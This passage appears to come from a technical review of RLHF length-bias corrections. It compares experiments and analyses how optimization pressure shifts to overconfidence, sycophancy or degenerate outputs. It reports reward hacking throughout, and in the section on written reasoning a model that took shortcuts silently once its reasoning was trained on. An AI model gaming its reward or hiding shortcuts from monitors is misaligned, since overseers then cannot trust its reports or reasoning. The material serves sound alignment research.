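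OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback for later training, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. It began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when trial users like the model. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first.

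## Experiments that compare corrections for length bias

Several studies have compared corrections for length bias on the same model and data, and their results conflict. In *ODIN*, the reward model with a separate output for length produced the best policies. When Fu and colleagues tried the same design, the resulting policy lost almost every comparison with the model it started from. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation nearly halved response length on one dataset with little loss of quality, but in another study it did not prevent a collapse. Differences in optimization pressure seem to explain much of the conflict, because a correction that works under moderate pressure can be far too weak when the KL coefficient is eight times smaller.

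### What remains once length is gone

*A Long Way to Go*, from 2023, compares corrections at several stages of RLHF. The researchers trained Llama-7B policies with PPO on three datasets. The preferences in WebGPT come from human raters. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both responses and was instructed to make one of them unhelpful. Factors other than length accounted for 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

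During PPO, the researchers tried four corrections:

- raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12
- standardizing rewards, by subtracting their running mean and dividing by their running standard deviation
- subtracting a length penalty
- omitting long responses and putting others from the same batch in their place

They also tried three separate changes to the reward model's training data: balancing the comparisons by length, adding pairs in which a response to the prompt beats a response to a different prompt, and keeping only the half of the comparisons about which an earlier reward model was least confident.

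The table shows the average response length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO, as judged by a panel of language models. "Failed" means the reward didn't rise during training.

| Correction | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Higher KL coefficient | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
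| Standardized rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |
| Long responses omitted | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Length-balanced comparisons | Failed | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Added mismatched pairs | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Only uncertain comparisons | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

On WebGPT, the higher KL coefficient nearly halved response length, but the resulting responses won only 45% of comparisons with those from standard PPO. Standardized rewards and omission shortened responses almost as much, and their responses won close to half of the comparisons. However, the length penalty and omission each failed on two of the three datasets, and stricter versions were more likely to fail. The tests cut responses off at 256 tokens, so the lengths for standard PPO may understate the problem.

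Many of these failures make sense because some of the reward models had learned little apart from length. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt averaged 0.72, so length accounted for about half of the variation in scores. The reward model agreed with raters on 61.5% of held-out comparisons. After balancing, agreement fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from.

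Balancing worked on Stack because the reward model still picked the preferred answer 61.9% of the time after the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained on it wrote shorter answers than the starting model and still beat standard PPO. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation, from 0.67 to 0.62. A developer can check the correlation within prompts and the reward model's accuracy after balancing before training a policy.

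The strong bias on WebGPT is surprising because raters there preferred the longer response only 55.7% of the time. But the reward model's confidence was low on most comparisons, and where it was high, the model tended to score the longer response higher, even when raters had preferred the shorter one. The researchers suspect that a small number of easy comparisons, in which length predicts the winner, dominate what the model learns.

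### Quality at equal length

A win rate is hard to interpret if the judge is also biased toward long responses. *ODIN* (2024) therefore compares methods by the best quality each reaches at a given average length. The researchers started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and ran a grid search over five PPO settings, including the learning rate, the KL coefficient and a limit on the reward. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses to 300 open-ended prompts with those of Vicuna-7B.

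Tuning helped, but the researchers found no simple rule for it. A higher KL coefficient kept responses short, but the policy stayed close to Vicuna-7B and scored lower. Once the researchers also clipped the reward, the KL coefficient made little difference near the starting length. Clipping raised quality when the limit was right, but a limit that was too tight kept the policy from learning what made the best responses better. A per-token penalty also improved quality at equal length.

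The reward model with a separate length head did better than all of these at average response lengths of 210 tokens or more (Vicuna-7B averages 220), even though the ordinary reward model had a larger tuning budget. Eight college students also compared policies with responses of similar length, on 60 prompts per comparison. They preferred the policies trained with the separate length head to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The study was small, but its results make it less likely that the advantage comes only from using GPT-4 as the judge.

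A comparison from December 2025 on 8-billion-parameter models also favors changing the reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* introduces DIR, which trains a small classifier to predict from the reward model's activations which of two responses is longer, while training the reward model to make this prediction harder. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, after PPO with each reward. The Llama 3.1 model had already been through RLHF, unlike the Llama 3 model.

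| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Penalty of 0.001 per token | 61.4% | 56.5% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 63.1% | 57.9% |
| Bu and colleagues' method | 63.9% | 57.7% |
| DIR | 66.2% | 59.3% |

The length penalty lowered the Llama 3.1 policy's accuracy from 83.9% to 76.0% on grade-school math and from 70.1% to 60.4% on coding. But the Llama 3 policy got slightly better at math with the same penalty, so length penalties don't always harm reasoning.

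The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the penalty, because the researchers fixed its strength at 0.001 but tried seven strengths for DIR. Raising DIR to ten times its usual strength made the reward model much better at the hard comparisons in one benchmark, but reduced its accuracy on the easy ones from 88.9% to 74.9%. Because strength can matter this much, a single untuned setting is weak evidence against penalties in general. The researchers also left the penalty out of their length-corrected AlpacaEval results, which would have been a more relevant test.

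One experiment compared DIR with the length term that Park and colleagues add to DPO. On Arena-Hard, the Llama 3.1 policy's win rate against its starting model was 44.1% with ordinary DPO, 46.6% with the length term and 49.1% with DIR's loss. Average response length hardly differed, at 701, 691 and 685 tokens respectively. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) likewise found that neither the length term nor a length penalty shortened responses much over repeated rounds of DPO. A method that tries to keep preferences from becoming more biased between rounds worked better.

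### Collapse under strong pressure

In a study first posted in 2025, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. Besides the caps described earlier, they tested ODIN, standardized rewards and several other corrections. One averages the parameters of five reward models trained with different learning rates and random seeds, so that their individual errors partly cancel. Another, min-max rescaling, maps the lowest score seen so far to 0 and the highest to 1.

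The table shows length-corrected win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The lengths are in the benchmark software's own units, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Correction | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| No correction | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Clipping around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
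| Standardized rewards | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Centered log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Averaged reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Centered sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Padding alone would not make a policy lose almost every comparison. The policy trained without a correction exploited whatever the reward model overrated, and length was only one symptom. In one example, a user asked for help with a presentation on chips in aerospace and got a string of technical and aerospace words that meant almost nothing.

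The sigmoid didn't remove the length bias either; its main effect was to prevent the collapse. The policy trained with it wrote responses about a third longer than the starting model's. In Li and colleagues' chat experiment, length doubled under ordinary GRPO with the same kind of sigmoid.

Fu and colleagues tested two simpler corrections over two passes through the data. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the policy's reward but improved its win rate, and lowering the ceiling on the score had a similar effect. They left both corrections out of the benchmark comparison, so the sigmoid may be no better than a well-chosen ceiling or KL coefficient.

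Fu and colleagues then compared the sigmoid with an uncorrected reward on four base models and a different dataset. Without a correction, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed, while both stayed stable with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse either way, and under GRPO it ended slightly higher without the sigmoid (84% against 81%). Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best checkpoint. It does keep quality high for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

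Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, found smaller differences on Llama 3 8B. They compared each correction with their own method, EPPO, which penalizes the policy if its activations shrink more in the final layer than the starting model's do. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred EPPO's response and how often it preferred the other correction's. The rest were ties. A smaller lead for EPPO means the other correction did better.

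| Opponent | Chat (AlpacaFarm) | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62% to 14% | 81% to 9% |
| Plain PPO | 68% to 12% | 66% to 13% |
| PPO with length penalty | 58% to 16% | 46% to 22% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 51% to 20% | 57% to 18% |
| Averaged reward models | 53% to 19% | 43% to 23% |
| ODIN | 56% to 16% | 35% to 26% |

Among these corrections, the KL penalty was the strongest baseline on the AlpacaFarm prompts, ODIN on summaries, and averaged reward models on another set of chat prompts. The corrections were not compared directly with each other, but the results suggest that the best one depends on the task, even when the base model and the judge stay the same.

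Miao and colleagues also tracked quality during training. With plain PPO, quality fell sharply late in training. The length penalty made training more stable, but quality still declined near the end. They attribute this decline to faults that a length penalty can't detect, such as excessive caution. The KL penalty prevented the decline but also limited how much the policy improved.

### Why the results conflict

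The three studies with the sharpest disagreements trained their policies under quite different conditions.

| | A Long Way to Go | ODIN | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Llama-7B | Vicuna-7B | Gemma2-2B |
| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0.0025 to 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Responses used in PPO | 10,000 to 13,000 | 22,000 | 33,000 |
| Policy reported | Stopping point chosen for each dataset | Best at each length | Last checkpoint |

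KL coefficients from different studies are usually hard to compare because reward models use different scales. Standardized rewards largely avoid this problem, since their standard deviation is always about 1. *A Long Way to Go* used standardized rewards with a KL coefficient of 0.04, and the policies won 41% to 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. Fu and colleagues used them with a coefficient of 0.005, which means eight times as much optimization pressure, and the policy collapsed. The models and data also differed, but the large difference in pressure is probably the main reason the results differed.

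A comparison within Fu and colleagues' results supports the same conclusion. Standardization and min-max rescaling both shift the scores, which does not affect the optimal policy, and divide them by a constant. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 and a range of 20 points, standardization would have the same effect as raising a KL coefficient of 0.005 to 0.0075, and min-max rescaling the same effect as raising it to 0.1. In the experiments, standardization left the policy at 0%, while min-max rescaling brought it to 67%.

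The sigmoid also weakens the optimization pressure. When a response scores three points above the reference, the sigmoid's slope is 0.045, which has about the same local effect as a KL coefficient of 0.11. Most of the sigmoid's advantage over the uncorrected reward might therefore come from scale, and its shape might account for only the four percentage points by which it beats min-max rescaling.

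Fu and colleagues blame an unstable critic, which may well play a part, but Llama 3.1 8B's win rate also fell from about 68% to 52% under uncorrected GRPO, which has no critic. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the best KL coefficient depends strongly on how reliable the feedback is, so no single value would suit every study, even on a common reward scale.

Longer training is a weaker explanation, because Gemma2-9B collapsed after about 2,600 training examples, far fewer than the Llama-7B policies had seen without collapsing. Training length does matter within a single setup, though. When Fu and colleagues extended training to a second pass, the policies with min-max rescaling and averaged reward models got worse, while the one with the sigmoid held steady. The sigmoid's shape may therefore help more in long runs than the one-pass results suggest.

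The papers disagree about clipping because *ODIN* clips rewards at fixed values, such as −4 and 4, whereas the limits in Fu and colleagues' version move with the running mean. Fu and colleagues also tested a fixed ceiling, which did help.

Length penalties differed greatly in size. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the penalty in *A Long Way to Go* subtracts 1 point per 100 tokens from a WebGPT response's reward, whereas the largest one that *ODIN* tried with PPO subtracts 0.1. That could explain why the first stopped the policy from learning and the second helped. But the penalty on RLCD was even larger, at 2 points per 100 tokens, and training worked there. RLCD's reward model was the most accurate of the three, at 80%, so the policy may have had more to learn from it once the penalty removed the benefit of longer responses.

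The collapse of ODIN's policy is harder to explain, because the original grid search covered the same KL coefficient of 0.005. The original PPO runs limited responses to 512 tokens, which prevented runaway length whatever the reward. The ODIN researchers also reported the best policies from many runs, while Fu and colleagues reported the last checkpoint of a single run. ODIN removes the correlation with length on existing comparisons, but it puts no upper limit on the quality score. Enough optimization can still push the policy toward strange responses that the quality head overrates.

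ODIN probably doesn't always fail this way, since Miao and colleagues' ODIN policy did better against EPPO than plain PPO did. In their experiments, adding EPPO's penalty to ODIN also improved on ODIN alone, with 62% wins on the AlpacaFarm prompts. None of these studies tried applying a sigmoid to ODIN's quality score, which would be an equally natural combination.

Judges' bias toward length can't explain differences this large. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, correcting for length lowered the win rate of min-max rescaling from 70.9% to 67.0%, and ODIN's very long responses scored 0% even without the correction. But a gap of a few points between a short policy and a long one could reflect the judge's preference for length, and the size of that effect varies with the dataset. In *A Long Way to Go*, choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model won 57% of comparisons on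 Stack, but only 48% on WebGPT.

### Missing comparisons

These studies support keeping optimization pressure low enough for the reward model being used, whatever other correction the developer applies. They also give reasonable evidence that training with a corrected reward model can produce better responses at a given length than adding a length penalty to an uncorrected one, provided the corrected model still scores good responses above bad ones. They don't support a general ranking of corrections, because the order changes with the dataset, the task and the KL coefficient.

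No study here trained policies with several corrections for sycophancy and compared the results. The DIR paper tested sycophancy and formatting only on the reward model's own choices, and its sycophancy test used a fixed phrase. Correcting for that phrase raised accuracy from 83.6% to 88.0% in one setting. Also correcting for length lowered it to 85.6%, so the two corrections interfered somewhat. It is unknown whether a policy trained on either reward model would flatter users less.

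Another gap is that no study has compared a tuned length cut-off with a tuned penalty and a retrained reward model. *A Long Way to Go* comes closest by omitting long responses from PPO. A fair test would train policies with each correction at several KL coefficients, then compare policies with equal response length and KL divergence. *ODIN* matches policies only on length.

The effects of model size and human judgment also need more study. The largest policy in the PPO comparisons had 9 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B-Base's stability suggests that newer models may behave differently. For Fu and colleagues' human check, two of the researchers rated 200 pairs of responses, all from training with the sigmoid. They agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs and with the automatic judge on about 75%.

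## Where optimization pressure goes after a correction

Studies of length corrections usually report response length and how often a judge prefers the responses. A policy that replaced wordiness with a different bias could still do well on both measures. Lamparth and colleagues checked for this by training a policy with a length penalty and measuring features that the penalty did not target. The responses became shorter, but the policy sounded more certain and got more trivia questions wrong.

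### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in Fein and colleagues' experiments. They ran GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback, a public collection of varied prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.02. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, set λ to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

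| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for written answers | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Baseline | Unchanged |
| Sycophancy | Baseline | No significant change |

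With no penalty (λ = 0), reinforcement learning left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. A developer who tested knowledge only with MMLU would have seen no harm.

A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but" takes up tokens, so a length penalty discourages it. The reward model also discourages hedging. Fein and colleagues found that hedging a correct answer made it less likely to win. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected optimization pressure from length to confidence.

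But accuracy fell much more than confidence rose. If both figures come from the same questions, the gap between how sure the policy sounded and how often it was right grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and the drop in accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points. Greater confidence may not have caused the wrong answers, because a shorter response also leaves less room to recall related facts before settling on an answer. That may matter less for multiple-choice questions with four options.

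This reward model may not have needed a length penalty. It already scored padded math solutions below concise ones, although its scores rose with length on more varied responses. The experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and two penalty weights, so it shows that the problem can occur in ordinary RLHF but not how common it is.

### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish five outcomes of a correction: clean success, contaminated success, substitution, overcorrection and no effect. They measure all changes relative to the policy trained without the correction.

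| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

"No effect" describes the trained policy. If the policy was barely exploiting the feature, it will end up much the same after the correction, even though the reward model's scores may change considerably and a test of the reward model could show a large improvement.

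Overcorrection happens either because a correction targets the right feature too strongly or because it targets a feature that carried real information about quality. Weakening the correction should help in the first case but only reduces the damage in the second. A developer can tell the two apart by applying the correction at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its strength. If any of these produces a better policy than no correction, the original correction was too strong. If quality drops at a quarter strength and keeps falling as the strength increases, the correction probably targets the wrong feature.

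Lamparth and colleagues classify their GRPO result as harmful substitution, which requires stated confidence to be a spurious feature. But the policy's confidence did predict whether it was right, as the 0.72 in the table indicates. If this also holds among different answers to a single question, confidence is relevant to quality by their own definition, and the result would count as overcorrection. The policy got worse either way, but overcorrection suggests trying a weaker length penalty next, while substitution suggests also correcting the reward for confidence.

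### Length and confidence in a worked example

Suppose the reference policy's responses to a prompt vary in length and confidence. Both follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from their averages. Their correlation is −0.6, because caveats make a response longer and less confident. The reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, though neither length nor confidence affects true quality.

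For a reward of this kind, the optimal policy keeps the same spread and only its averages move. In the proofs of Lamparth and colleagues, each average shifts by κ times the feature's own weight plus κ times the correlation times the other feature's weight:

shift in length = κ · (w_length − 0.6 · w_confidence)

shift in confidence = κ · (w_confidence − 0.6 · w_length)

At κ = 1, ordinary training raises length by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and changes confidence by 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Although the reward model favors confidence, the policy becomes slightly less confident because the pull toward long, hedged responses is stronger. A developer examining this policy would find no sign of a bias toward confidence.

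Deleting the length weight exposes the bias toward confidence. Relative to the reference policy, length now shifts by −0.3 and confidence by +0.5. Responses get shorter even though the reward no longer depends on length, because confident responses tend to be short.

A constraint can instead hold average length at the reference level. This requires a Lagrange multiplier λ of 0.7, which reduces the length weight to 0.3. Confidence then rises by 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. A hard cut-off on individual responses has the same effect on average length and confidence if it forbids every response more than 0.86 standard deviations longer than the reference average.

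| Correction | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Length weight deleted | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Average length held fixed | 0 | +0.32 |
| Cut-off at 0.86 standard deviations | 0 | +0.32 |

Whichever correction the developer uses, confidence rises by 0.6 for every unit that length falls, compared with no correction. This is because a correction that depends only on length multiplies the probability of all equally long responses to a prompt by the same factor, so it doesn't change the policy's confidence among responses of a given length. It only makes shorter responses more common, and those are more confident.

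Constraints therefore redirect optimization pressure too. This conclusion follows from the exact solution of the training objective, which real training only approximates. The experiment tested a penalty rather than a cap, so it does not confirm the conclusion.

The same reasoning supports a quick check before applying a length correction. The developer samples several responses to each prompt from the uncorrected policy and compares the short ones with the long ones. If the short ones are more confident and less accurate, a correction that shortens responses will probably make the policy more confident and less accurate too. The check is less reliable if the correction makes responses much shorter than any the uncorrected policy writes.

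A correction can also reduce a bias it doesn't target. If the correlation in the example were +0.6, ordinary training would raise length by 1.3 and confidence by 1.1. Deleting the length weight would reduce these shifts to 0.3 and 0.5.

### How the redirected pressure grows

With average length held fixed, the shift in confidence is 0.32κ, which reaches 1.6 standard deviations at κ = 5. The developer can't detect this shift from the multiplier λ, which stays at 0.7 for every κ in this example, unlike the penalty on agreement, which had to rise with pressure.

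The redirection is stronger if the developer trains to a fixed KL divergence instead of with a fixed β. At κ = 1, ordinary training moves the policy 0.325 nats, while training with the length constraint moves it only 0.08 because the policy no longer shifts toward longer responses. If the developer keeps training until the policy has moved 0.325 nats, κ roughly doubles and confidence rises by about 0.65 instead of 0.32.

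Standardizing rewards can have a similar effect. In the example, deleting the length weight reduces the standard deviation of the reward from 0.81 to 0.5. If the training algorithm then rescales the rewards to their earlier spread, the weight on confidence grows by a factor of 1.6, and the shift in confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.81. A correction can also increase the spread if the features' contributions to the reward partly canceled out before it. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the spread before and after a correction, and they define a version of the correction that keeps the spread constant. If confidence still changes under that version, a difference in scale can't explain it.

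### Why a fixed set of responses cannot settle the question

Reward model benchmarks use responses collected in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such an audit distribution can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if every response's true quality is measured perfectly.

The proof constructs four cases with the same audit responses, reward model, correction and true reward, so every possible audit score is also the same. The cases differ only in the reference policy, which leads to a different outcome in each.

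Suppose the two-feature example gains a third feature, so that the reward is length plus confidence plus quality, each with a weight of 1. People care only about quality, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. At κ = 1, setting the length weight to zero changes the average of each remaining feature by the negative of its correlation with length under the reference policy.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
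|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

A corrected reward model can improve a developer's model if that model's long answers are full of filler, but make its answers worse if the long ones contain useful detail. The reward model's benchmark score is the same in both cases.

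Some evidence suggests that benchmark scores mislead in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. They also cite a finding that high scores can fail to carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

The proof does not rule out an audit on the reference policy's own responses. A developer can measure the relevant correlations in those responses, then weight each response by exp(κ · r) to predict what the trained policy will do. This should work under weak pressure, but under strong pressure the prediction depends on high-scoring responses that are too rare to sample. A penalty computed in advance has the same problem. A benchmark that checks only which of two responses scores higher also can't detect a change in the scale of the scores.

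A second theorem gives a test that does work, which identifies the outcome from the average of each spurious feature and the average true quality under both trained policies. The result follows almost directly from the definitions. The hard part is obtaining the averages, which requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of the features that could change.

The audit responses can also affect the correction, because many methods use them to estimate how large the bias is. In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, reward varied nonlinearly with length, so the estimated slope depended on how long the audit responses were. The simulation compared two cases with the same reward model, true reward and reference policy. When the audit responses' average length matched the reference policy's, the method estimated a length weight of 1.0, and removing it lowered true quality by 0.10. When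 they were 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the estimate was −1.4, and removing it raised true quality by 0.14.

### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-N to re-test Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' probe with five reward models.

The calibration worked very well by its usual measure, reducing the average size of the correlation between score and length across all responses to AlpacaEval's prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models ended up favoring shorter responses, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than before calibration. On grade-school math, all five models ended up favoring longer responses, and the correlation was again stronger than before in the four newer ones.

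Pooling responses to different prompts can make the calibration penalize longer answers even when the reward model has no length bias. Suppose prompts that need longer answers also tend to receive higher scores, by about one point per 100 words, while length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. The calibration removes this rise as if it were bias, so an answer that is 50 words longer than another answer to the same prompt loses half a point. In math, the calibration may instead favor longer answers, because hard problems lead to long answers with low scores.

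The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models after calibration and rose for two others, and accuracy on grade-school math fell by 3.6 points for one. Two of these declines were larger than sampling error would explain, and they could reflect either overcorrection or harmful substitution, since the researchers did not measure other spurious features in this test. The probe improved quality with four of the five reward models.

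A developer can avoid the pooling problem by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before estimating the bias. This requires several responses per prompt, which usually take little compute to generate.

### What 30 studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, counting the two corrections they re-tested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve evaluated the policy's responses and reported better quality, but did not report the effect on a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of the policy's responses. None of the 30 measured the confidence stated in the policy's responses, although a length correction is likely to affect it.

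The review concludes that no method has been shown to remove a bias without side effects. A method can fall short of that demanding standard without having failed. In the twelve studies that reported better quality, a developer might accept a small change in some other feature. The larger worry is that the quality is often judged by a language model. If that model is also biased toward confident answers, a policy that has become overconfident may appear to have improved.

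Some earlier studies had found similar effects without treating them as a general problem. As one example, Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues' experiments, in which faults remained after a length penalty. They also cite research on image classifiers, where training a model to ignore one misleading cue can make it rely more on another. For instance, a classifier that no longer uses the background to identify an animal might rely more on fur texture.

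### Pressure on a model's written reasoning

Pressure can also move to a less visible form of the same flaw. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small run that applied training directly to the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

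Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during this run, which did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions in the first run.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number taken openly fell by only about 10%, while the number taken silently roughly quadrupled. This is leakage, because the training suppressed a sign of the flaw but not the flaw itself. A developer who counted only the shortcuts taken openly would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer.

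### Testing a correction on the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the responses that result from optimizing the corrected reward. A developer can do this in five steps:

1. List the features that might change, including at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy.
2. Starting from the same reference policy, optimize the reward with and without the correction, using best-of-N or a short PPO or GRPO run.
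3. Compare true quality and the average of every listed feature between the two sets of responses.
4. Compare the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction.
5. Repeat the test with a reference policy from a different model family.

A length penalty could favor sycophancy, which has been linked to shorter responses. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. This may be because it takes more words to explain tactfully what someone did wrong.

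The GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, but it measured how often the policy flipped its answer, which may miss gentler flattery. In the Reddit data, too, the link with length appeared only in open-ended responses. When the researchers asked separately for a simple verdict, they found no reliable association with length.

The test also has to use enough optimization pressure. Best-of-N with a small N takes little compute, but a side effect barely visible there may become large in a long GRPO run, and the direction of a change can reverse as pressure rises. A sensible approach would be to reject bad corrections early with best-of-N, then test the rest at the KL coefficient intended for the final policy. Quality tests should include tasks with written answers that can be checked, since the harm in the GRPO experiment did not show up in MMLU scores.

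Two trained policies will always differ slightly, so the developer needs a threshold for which differences to count. Lamparth and colleagues suggest counting a change only if it exceeds what sampling error would produce, for example about two standard errors. With ten features and independent errors, this rule would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. They accept false alarms to miss fewer real side effects, which seems reasonable when the next step is only to run more seeds.

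Even when tests find no new bias after a correction, that result applies only to the features they measured. A policy might respond to a length penalty by using more jargon or leaving out warnings, and nobody would notice unless they measured those changes. Correcting several biases together doesn't remove this limitation, because optimization pressure can still move to a feature the developer left out.

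Averages can also hide a change in a listed feature. If a policy became more confident when it was wrong and less confident when it was right, its average confidence could stay at 0.80. The developer would detect this only by comparing confidence on right and wrong answers, as Lamparth and colleagues did in the GRPO experiment.
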